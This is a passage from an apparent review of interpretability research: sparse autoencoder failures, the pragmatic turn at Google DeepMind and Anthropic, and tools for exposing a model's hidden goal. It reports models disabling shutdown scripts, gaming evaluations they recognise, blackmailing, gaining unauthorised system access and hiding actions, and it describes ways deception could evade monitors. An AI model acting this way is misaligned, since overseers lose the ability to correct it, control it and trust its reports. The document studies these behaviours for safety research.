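Some of the information in a model's activations never reaches an autoencoder's latents. Researchers often report how much of the variation in the activations an autoencoder reproduces, but the model's performance may depend heavily on the part left out. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) estimated that GPT-4 running on reconstructed activations performed only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

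This measure shows why a small rise in loss can matter, because predictions improve very slowly as training grows. Suppose a model's loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computing power used to train it. Cutting *C* to a tenth then raises the loss by only 12%, since 10^0.05 is about 1.12. In this example, if obtaining readable latents raises the loss by 12%, the model predicts only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

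The sparsity penalty can also distort what latents mean. Suppose a model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the animal is a dog, so a dog is (1, 1). An autoencoder could describe a dog with two latents, each with an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. It could also use a single dog latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) and an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both are accurate, but training favours the second because its penalty is lower. The "animal" latent then responds to cats and horses but not to dogs.

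Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in 2024. They studied latents that seemed to respond to words beginning with a certain letter, and found that these missed some words because more specific latents responded instead. Absorption is especially worrying for monitoring, because a latent for deception could look reliable in every example someone checks and still fail to respond to one particular kind of deception.

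If autoencoders were discovering a fixed set of features, two of them trained on the same data should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 by changing only the random numbers used to start training. With an autoencoder of about 131,000 latents trained on the model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents appeared in both versions. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a matching latent for Arabic script in two different models, but Arabic script is an unusually distinctive pattern. Latents that appear in only one autoencoder may still describe real patterns, but they cannot be part of a single correct list of features.

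Autoencoders can find readable latents even in an untrained model. Heap and colleagues (2025) applied them to transformers whose parameters were random numbers, and automated ratings of the latents were about as high as for trained transformers. This is possible because text has its own patterns, and a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent for legal terms in a network that has learned nothing about law. Bricken and colleagues had seen a clearer difference between their trained one-layer model and the same model with shuffled weights. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that the automated ratings that became standard could miss this difference.

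### The 2026 sanity checks

In February 2026, researchers in Russia ran tests with artificial data whose true features they knew and with autoencoders that they had prevented from learning properly (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). For the first test, they created 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding together about 20 of them. They gave four types of autoencoder the right number of latents and the right level of sparsity, though nobody knows either value for a real model.

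When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. The first version of the paper reported that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. A revised version gives 7–9% for three of the types and 43% for the fourth, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of latents to be active at once. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The autoencoders found almost none of the rarest features, and a feature behind a rarely used goal would be one of these.

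When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered only 3. So the failure is avoidable, at least in an artificial setting. But TopK had no such advantage on a real model.

For the tests on real models, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with some parts kept at or near random values. One version had fixed random directions. Another started with random directions and could move each one slightly, keeping its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or more. A third had fixed random encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent is active. The table shows results for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B. "Probing" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, and "editing" measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering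 others.

| Autoencoder | Variation reproduced | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated ratings of how understandable the latents were also barely differed, at 0.88 for the nearly random directions and 0.90 for full training. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that standard tests cannot show whether an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. For example, with tens of thousands of latents, one will probably match almost any concept reasonably well by chance.

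The paper's summary makes the random versions look slightly better than they were, because it compares full training with whichever version did best on each test. No single random version in the table matches the trained autoencoder on every test. Full training was significantly better at reproducing activations in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

The "nearly random" directions are also less random than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the starting one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. An autoencoder restricted in this way could therefore still have learned a good deal about the model's features. The results for the fully fixed directions are harder to dismiss, especially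 on probing, though these directions did clearly worse on editing. Korznikov and colleagues presented their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a judgment of the method.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

In most of these comparisons, the simpler method was given information that researchers may not have. A linear probe needs labelled examples and a prompt has to name its target, so they are little help to someone looking for a goal they do not suspect the model has. A fairer test of autoencoders would measure how often they help people find something unexpected.

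The teams that reported negative results also saw this happen. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best latents for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, because the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the main test. The autoencoder therefore probably contributed to the linear probe's success, because the probe might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts.

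Kantamneni and colleagues made two similar discoveries. In a dataset for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, a latent for punctuation did surprisingly well, and they found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent's classifications differed from many of the labels and were often correct. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and classified a quarter of the labels as wrong. On the mislabelled examples, this single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

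But the team found that they could have used logistic regression to notice both problems. For the first, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. An autoencoder can still separate patterns that a classifier would combine into one, and free collections of latents with descriptions are already available. These advantages are reasons to keep it as a convenient tool, but they fall well short of what people had hoped for in 2024.

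Better autoencoders might be more useful. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include it. In the animal example, the smallest group might have room for "animal" but not for "dog", so the "animal" latent would have to respond to dogs as well. Smith and colleagues thought this fairly small change had greatly reduced absorption, and took this as a sign that researchers could fix some of the known faults.

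So far, such improvements have not changed the overall results much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024, including Matryoshka, and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant. Matryoshka was among the three types that recovered only 7–9% of the features in the artificial data.

### What to learn from a strong baseline

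Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to how Google DeepMind's team interpreted its experiment. He thought that even an autoencoder that perfectly separated a model's activations into understandable parts might not produce probes that cope better with new data. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not specifically a claim about autoencoders. Another commenter added that a model's own concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the one in the dataset, so a latent could match the model's concept and still get some of the labels wrong.

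A member of the team replied that they wanted tools for tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. They would have been happy even if the autoencoders had done slightly worse than the linear probe. The large gap suggested that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts, or that the model did not represent harmful intent as a single concept.

Marks drew two lessons from cases where a simple method matches or beats an autoencoder. First, the task was less impressive than it had seemed, so an earlier success on it is weaker evidence for autoencoders. Second, interpretability beats other methods on fewer tasks than had been thought, which makes the whole field less important.

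The weight each lesson deserves depends on the baseline. If another interpretability method does just as well, the result is mostly a reason to credit that method instead of autoencoders. If a method that does not depend on understanding the model does better, the second lesson applies. Marks put most linear probes in this group, because people usually use them only as classifiers, without examining the directions they find. His own example was searching the training data by meaning, which had worked well in an auditing game, an exercise in finding a model's hidden goal.

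By this standard, the four tests reflect badly on interpretability research beyond sparse autoencoders. Prompting, fine-tuning and ordinary classifiers won most of them, and none of these methods requires understanding what happens inside a model.

Marks still saw a role for interpretability in correcting a model when people know what is wrong but lack the data to fix it by training. He and his colleagues had worked on a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They used latents to find and remove the gender information, without any labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, but he expected there to be harder cases with no such shortcut.

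### Which hopes the tests damaged

The results count most strongly against enumerative safety, which depends on having a complete list of a model's features. Current autoencoders lose information, miss rare features, leave gaps in common ones and produce a different list each time. Failing to find a latent for a dangerous goal is therefore very weak evidence that the model has no such goal. Marks thought that people who had been counting on a complete list needed to change their minds a lot. He had never counted on one himself, because he regarded autoencoders as a sophisticated way of grouping activations. He also thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

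The linear probe's near-perfect score means that Gemma's activations contained information about harmful intent in a form that a very simple method could read. So the tests do not show that activations are a poor place to look for danger, nor do they show that models lack understandable features. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probe worked, and suggested that developers could already use such probes to monitor their most advanced models with little compute.

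The Google DeepMind team deprioritised research on sparse autoencoders because of accumulated evidence rather than any single experiment. They pointed to failures on several tasks, a growing list of technical faults, and successes that came mostly from narrow or artificial problems. They argued that if autoencoders were a great advance, it should not have been so hard to find a good use for them.

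## Why did the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic turn to near-term safety work?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back their research on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, and by December they had given up full reverse-engineering as their main aim. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Google DeepMind's team were largely reacting to what interpretability had failed to do, while Anthropic's put more weight on what they now needed interpretability for.

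### The March 2025 decision

Smith and colleagues announced the first step when they published their results on harmful requests. They would deprioritise basic research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment" but keep using them as a tool. They called their own probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and the decision also rested on the other teams' results.

Smith and colleagues thought that existing autoencoders were far from capturing a definitive set of a model's own concepts, and they were not sure that such a set exists. They expected related methods, including the transcoders used in circuit tracing, to have similar limits. But they said it was extremely hard to tell a fundamental fault from one that researchers could fix, and they might return to the subject if someone made significant progress on the main problems. In the meantime, they planned to compare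 models before and after training, to study model organisms of deception (models trained to deceive so that researchers can test methods on them), and to interpret models that reason in writing before they answer.

By December the team were more critical of how they had worked. They had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reproduced activations with a given number of active latents. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they wrote that in the six months after Anthropic's first results they had learned little about whether autoencoders could make any activation understandable. Nobody knew what a particular score meant. An autoencoder that reproduces 85% of the variation in a model's activations scores better than one that reproduces 80%, but neither figure shows whether the autoencoder would help to catch a lie. The team thought they had learned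 far more from the practical tests.

### Nanda's change of view

Neel Nanda, the team's head, had once believed that interpretability was a realistic way, and perhaps the only way, to build highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. The argument is that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake the computation behind its words. In 2025, Nanda explained in a personal capacity why he no longer agreed that interpretability could provide such safeguards, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recently argued it could.

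He thought people who made this argument held behavioural tests to a strict standard that they did not apply to interpretability. Interpretability tools also miss things, and a clever enough model might learn to arrange its computation so that the tools could not read it. He especially doubted that anyone could prove a network contained no circuit for deception, the kind of guarantee that had made full reverse-engineering attractive. Researchers would have to know how much of the network they needed to explain, and he asked whether that was 90%, 99% or 99.99%. He guessed that important abilities such as deception belong to the part of a network with a clear structure, but he could not rule out that they depend on its many messy rules of thumb. He was not very confident in the forecast as a whole, partly because large numbers of AI systems doing research might make breakthroughs he could not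 foresee.

Nanda wanted developers to combine several imperfect safeguards. Interpretability would not have to be more accurate than other methods, as long as it made different mistakes. Suppose developers run two checks on every answer, a probe and a second model that reads the first model's written reasoning, and each check misses 20% of deceptive answers. If the misses are unrelated, only 4% of deceptive answers get past both. If both checks miss the same answers, 20% still get past. Nanda also suggested using steering vectors to make a model believe it was not being tested, which Anthropic's team later did.

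Nanda repeated his change of view in an interview for the *80,000 Hours* podcast. The host, Wiblin, introduced Nanda's most ambitious vision of the field as "probably dead". Nanda himself said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", as quoted in *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. He saw no realistic prospect of the robust guarantees that some people wanted. He added that the field had already produced things useful for safety, and could produce many more if it became more pragmatic.

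### The pragmatic procedure

On 1 December 2025, the team published a way of choosing and judging research that followed from this view. For a project with a definite goal, it has five steps:

1. **Start with a theory of change.** This is an account of how the research could help to make advanced AI safe.
2. **Choose a North Star.** This is a narrower problem whose solution would be a real step towards that goal.
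3. **Choose a proxy task.** Researchers usually cannot study the future systems they are worried about, so they need a measurable task on today's models. It is a good choice if success would convince them that they had made progress towards the North Star.
4. **Try the simplest methods first.** These include changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe and steering.
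5. **Develop a new method only if these fail.** The researchers should then compare it with the simple ones.

For example, one theory of change is that developers need to catch an AI that is scheming against them. A possible North Star is detecting deception in future systems, and a proxy task is detecting lies that today's models tell without being set up to lie, such as when a model fakes test results and then lies when asked about them.

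Other projects begin with curiosity instead of a task. For these, the team advised researchers to choose a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, explore it for a fixed time, and then look for a task or prediction that would show whether they had learned anything real. The team aimed for two weeks of exploration and paused every few days to ask what the main idea was. Researchers who hadn't found a suitable task or prediction by the end could extend the time once, but should then move on.

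In one project the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin studied what a language model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a model's predictions before and after this training and found the largest differences at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the model goes back to correct itself. If someone supplied the "Wait", the original model was fairly good at continuing. This suggested that it could already go back over its work but did not do so at the right times. To test this, they had the original model write the text, used the trained model only to signal when it should go back, and applied a steering vector to make it do so. The combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's advantage. The team wanted tests like this, whose results did not depend on anyone's interpretation of a latent.

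The advice to start with simple methods came partly from an experiment on shutdown. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve maths problems on a computer that would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, and they did not go on to examine its activations. The explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

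The team accepted that much of this was not mechanistic interpretability. They had previously used a model's internals only to understand it. Now they would take on any work that either used a model's internals, even if only to control it, or helped explain its behaviour, even if only by reading its output. They argued that interpretability researchers were well suited to this work because they were used to handling activations and testing several explanations of a puzzling result.

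### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The post's main example came from Anthropic. According to the Google DeepMind team, when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When a group led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, which Nanda published the day after the post, also used case studies to introduce the change.

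The team described the project in the terms of their procedure. The theory of change is that developers need to measure how well aligned future models are. The North Star is to stop models behaving differently when they are tested, and the proxy task is to suppress evaluation awareness in a current model that has it. More realistic tests are an obvious solution but hard to make, partly because models can recognise text written by other language models. The team tried steering as a simple alternative. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, although the team would have expected them to be good at isolating an abstract concept like evaluation awareness.

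The experiment showed that the score of 0% was misleading, but not how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. The steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the 8% could be too low. It could also be too high, because the vector might also have affected concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused some of the misbehaviour. The Google DeepMind team did not think this had happened, but said it was important to check. They also considered today's alignment tests highly contrived.

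Lindsey's account of how the project began does not fully match the procedure. It started when someone steered the model towards treating the scenario as real use, to see what would happen, and found that it blackmailed people more often. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without increasing blackmail, so the group had to explore further to understand the results. Simply searching for the vector that produced the most blackmail would have made the final rate reflect their choice of vector instead of the model's behaviour.

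Lindsey found objective tasks useful for checking a final result, but was wary of focusing on them during the research. Another project he supervised began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", and its researchers explored for a month or two before they had a result they could test. The Google DeepMind team thought this freedom suited his group, who had good judgement and early access to new models, but would suit most researchers less well. The Sonnet case is therefore good evidence for testing simple methods on real models, but weaker evidence for choosing the task first.

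### What Google DeepMind's reasons rested on

The team gave several reasons for the change, and only some of them came from experiments.

| Reason | Basis |
|---|---|
| Ambitious interpretability had made disappointing progress | The team's overall judgement of their own work and other people's |
| Sparse autoencoders leave large errors that show no sign of disappearing | Experiments, including the finding that larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones missed |
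| Sparse autoencoders did not help enough with practical tasks | Experiments on probing and unlearning |
| Networks repair themselves, so disabling a part gives unclear results | Experiments, such as those that found backup heads in GPT-2 small |
| Models now work through long reasoning, tools and repeated exchanges, which are harder to reverse-engineer | Mainly an argument about complexity |
| Models now show more behaviour worth studying | Observed cases, such as evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, which researchers had barely seen before 2025 |

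These experiments do not show that full reverse-engineering is impossible, and the team said they could not rule out that it would work with more time and investment. But they thought an additional researcher would probably do the most good on practical safety tasks, and they wanted ambitious research to pass the same kind of practical test as everything else.

That claim also depended on how soon the work had to produce results. The team wanted results within about ten years. They especially valued work that would be ready in two to five years, because they took seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) would arrive by then. Someone who expected to have several decades could accept all the experimental results and still choose reverse-engineering.

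The Google DeepMind team denied that they had changed direction to prove their usefulness to Google. They answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether they were just giving up. They were giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but they still wanted to make advanced AI safe and no longer thought that required complete reverse-engineering. By the time they wrote the post, they thought the promise of the new approach was a stronger argument for the change than the failures of the old one.

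### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Lindsey said that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed for full understanding in the long term, but over the past year had focused more on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had also begun research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction, without necessarily starting from its smallest parts.

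One reason was that developers may be losing their easiest way to monitor models, which is to read what they write, including their reasoning before they answer. This can catch many problems, but it works less well if a model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings do not show that either model was hiding anything. But a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning could also plan something harmful that way, and a monitor that reads only text would miss it. Lindsey concluded that methods for monitoring activations directly had become more urgent.

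Another reason was that models had misbehaved outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were in cybersecurity tests with their usual safeguards deliberately switched off, and they reached the internet because an outside company had set up the test environment wrongly. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

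Investigators of such an incident want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and what in its situation led it to act. Lindsey called these natural questions for interpretability, and said the team had recently put a lot of work into answering them. He also mentioned cases in which models had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and in such cases investigators can put little trust in the model's own explanation.

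The team have kept much of their older work, including basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training. They have not abandoned sparse autoencoders. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, called them a valuable tool and introduced a new version. Other recent methods try to read a model's thoughts without first dividing it into parts. For example, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe activations in ordinary language.

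Another of these methods, the Jacobian lens, translates a middle layer's activations into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number later in a network would change if each activation at an earlier layer changed slightly. The lens uses an average of these tables over many positions in text. For the earlier question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played, a good translation might include "California" before the model answered "Sacramento". The original method counts every position equally, although some are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, calculating a separate table for each group and learning how much weight to give each one. This mostly meant discarding the groups that gave poor translations. The new version showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but it does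 not explain how the network carries them out.

### Two changes with different causes

Google DeepMind's main complaint was that years of ambitious research had produced too little. Anthropic turned to near-term work because people investigating a recent incident cannot wait for a complete theory of the model. That would be true even if reverse-engineering had been going well, so Anthropic's change is not independent evidence that the older programme had failed.

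The teams also wrote at different times, and this shaped their views of written reasoning. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team called it a "remarkably convenient and powerful" source of evidence and cited its success in the shutdown case as one reason to try simple methods first. By the end of 2026, Lindsey was arguing that interpretability mattered more because written reasoning was becoming less reliable. These positions are compatible, since researchers following the pragmatic procedure should look inside a model when simpler methods stop working.

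Google DeepMind's team also thought that more capable models had given them better problems to study. Since at least the Sonnet 4.5 project, Lindsey's group had been doing the kind of work that Google DeepMind's team recommended, so the December 2026 statement describes a change that had been under way at Anthropic for some time.

### The danger of proxy tasks

The main risk of the pragmatic approach is that researchers get better at the proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people try to maximise it. The Google DeepMind team gave the example of a lie detector that only recognises a model explicitly thinking "I should lie now". It could score very well on a test full of such cases and still miss a model that was deceiving people strategically.

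The team advised researchers to check regularly for ways a proxy could differ from the real goal, to test methods on different kinds of data, and to change the proxy if it stopped tracking that goal. They applied this advice to an auditing game by Marks and colleagues, which they admired. A small part of the training data given to the investigators was obviously suspicious, so some successful methods amounted to a sophisticated search of the data. The team doubted that such a search would work on a model with a real hidden goal.

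Such checks depend on researchers noticing the difference, which is hard when the North Star concerns systems that do not exist yet. The team accepted that some problems currently have no good proxy, and usually advised waiting in these cases. For instance, they thought it very important to detect deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, but they knew too little about what such models would be like to study this productively.

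Critics worried that the approach would also discourage research whose value nobody can measure in advance. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has overhead that black-box methods (which use only a model's inputs and outputs) do not, and that if both have to compete on the same tasks, the winning research will survive even if it produces little understanding. A commenter on the team's post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, and thought that demanding a theory of change would steer people away from important discoveries.

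The team had conceded in the post that they might be giving up some breakthroughs, and that they disagreed among themselves about how much undirected research to do. They wanted some researchers to keep doing it, but expected too many to choose it because they enjoy it. They also said the two-week limit was a time to decide whether to go on, so a researcher who still had ideas or saw signs of progress could continue.

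## Can interpretability expose a goal that a model hides?

Researchers who study hidden goals usually use a proxy task called an auditing game, like those Olah's team had played with image classifiers by 2019. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published one in which auditors had to find a language model's secret motive. Newer tools for reading activations have since exposed that motive in some attempts, but most attempts by AI investigators have failed.

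### The auditing game

The motive concerned reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later studied a version of the same model, describe its training in two stages:

1. The model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, read invented documents about a paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor.
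2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The model put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models would give such recipes high scores. To win, an auditor had to find the motive behind dozens of odd habits, not just the habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and that three found the motive. Those three had access to the model's parameters and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model.

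The researchers later found that semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning, also worked well. This made the result less of a success for sparse autoencoders than it had first seemed, and Marks acknowledged that it also reduced the credit due to interpretability in general.

A follow-up gave another reason to doubt the autoencoders. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), an AI agent replaced the human teams and solved the game in 13% of runs, or 42% when the researchers pooled many runs. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose data left out the invented documents. That fits the Google DeepMind team's suspicion that some successful methods amounted to searching the data, which might not work on a model with a real hidden goal.

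### Activation oracles

Later tools tried to read secrets from activations without the data that had produced them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. One of their test models plays Taboo, in which it helps the user to guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. To find the word, the researchers do the following:

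1. They run the Taboo model on a prompt and record its activations halfway through the network.
2. They give the oracle a prompt that contains a placeholder for each recorded activation, followed by a question about the secret word.
3. After the oracle's second layer, they add each recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

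The researchers scale *v* to the length of *h* before adding it. If *h* has a length of 10 and *v* is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, they add (6, 8).

The oracle starts as a copy of the model from before it learned the secret. It then trains on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a film review is positive), and predictions of the words just before or after the recorded activations. None of these activations come from a model with a planted secret, but the oracle still named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, and scored 59% against 52% on a test with hidden instructions. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three secret-keeping tests.

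An oracle might answer such questions by reconstructing the text around an activation and reasoning about that text, a problem known as text inversion. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, then used prompts containing only a person's name. The oracles for open models gave the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. They therefore recovered some information that was not in the prompt, but not reliably.

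*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports an outside test of the oracles and attributes many of their apparent successes to text inversion. Other answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and the oracles confidently invented details when pressed for specifics. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports modest improvements from better training data.

Developers may also have no copy of the model from before it acquired a hidden goal, and an activation oracle built from a later copy can miss that goal. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles built from models that already kept a secret word seldom recovered it. A forum post reported much the same for planted habits in two other test models. It also noted that some unwanted behaviour emerges during a model's earliest training, when there may be no clean version to start from.

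### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle also needs someone to ask the right question. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026 do not. They consist of two language models, a verbaliser that turns an activation *h* into a short text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an estimate *ĥ*. Training reduces the average error:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

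Both begin as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one being read. At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, since it has never received activations as input. The team therefore starts by training both on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be considering at the end of a passage. Each later round of training works like this:

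1. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor produces an estimate from each one.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write explanations that lead to small errors, while ordinary training improves the reconstructor.

If, for example, "a verse about an animal" leads to an error of 0.5 and "a couplet about to end in 'rabbit'" leads to an error of 0.3, training favours the second explanation. In the team's experiments, the share of variation in the activations that the pair reproduced rose from about 0.3–0.4 after the summaries to 0.6–0.8, which still left at least a fifth of the variation missing.

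### Were the explanations faithful?

The loss doesn't require explanations to be true, or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for several ways they could mislead. If the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code, rewording an explanation should have ruined the reconstruction. But paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made only a small difference.

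The team also tested whether the explanations described something that influenced the model. Using the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit with Claude Opus 4.6, they edited an explanation by replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and changing related words. They then ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activations changed the rhyme about half the time.

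That edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, but a second experiment is harder to explain that way. Opus's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the team edited the explanations to say that even numbers were penalised, Opus gave odd numbers more often. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

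In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They confirmed this by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

Many of the details in the explanations were false. One explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. The rate of false statements about the text was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers could check statements about the text against the text itself, but they had no comparable record for checking statements about the model's goals.

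### Finding the motive without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the auditing game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the investigator found the motive in 12–15% of runs when it had the new tool but no access to the training data. Without the new tool, it succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the explanations for that answer, and found the habit described as a known bias of reward models.

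This is the best result so far for reading a hidden motive from activations. The autoencoder started as a copy of the model that had read the invented documents, as it would in a real audit, but was then trained only on general text. It still revealed the motive, which the oracles had failed to do.

The experiment depended on some prior knowledge. The team read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a representation of reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

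Semantic search also remained a strong alternative to the new tool. Investigators who could search only the early training data often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the tool gave them no advantage. The tool did help those who could search all the data, because they tended to look in the later training data, which didn't contain the documents. It helped investigators find the reason for the model's odd habits, but not significantly more of the habits.

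### Suspicions that Claude did not mention

Anthropic also used the method before releasing Opus 4.6, to look for signs that the model recognized evaluations without saying so. In a test of whether it would blackmail an engineer, Opus declined and did not mention any suspicion that it was being tested, but one of the method's explanations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

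To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test if the explanation for any token mentioned one. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but less than 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion.

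Because nobody can directly observe whether Opus believed it was being tested, the team checked whether the measure changed when that belief probably did. The measure rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote prompts from eleven tests to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven.

The percentages are useful mainly for comparisons, since checking more tokens would probably raise them. On the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the model's output did, because the 50 tokens often missed the passage expressing suspicion of a test. Recognising a benchmark is also not a goal, and a model can do it without intending to deceive anyone. Still, the finding means developers cannot assume that a model is behaving as it would in real use when its output doesn't mention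 being tested.

### The Jacobian lens

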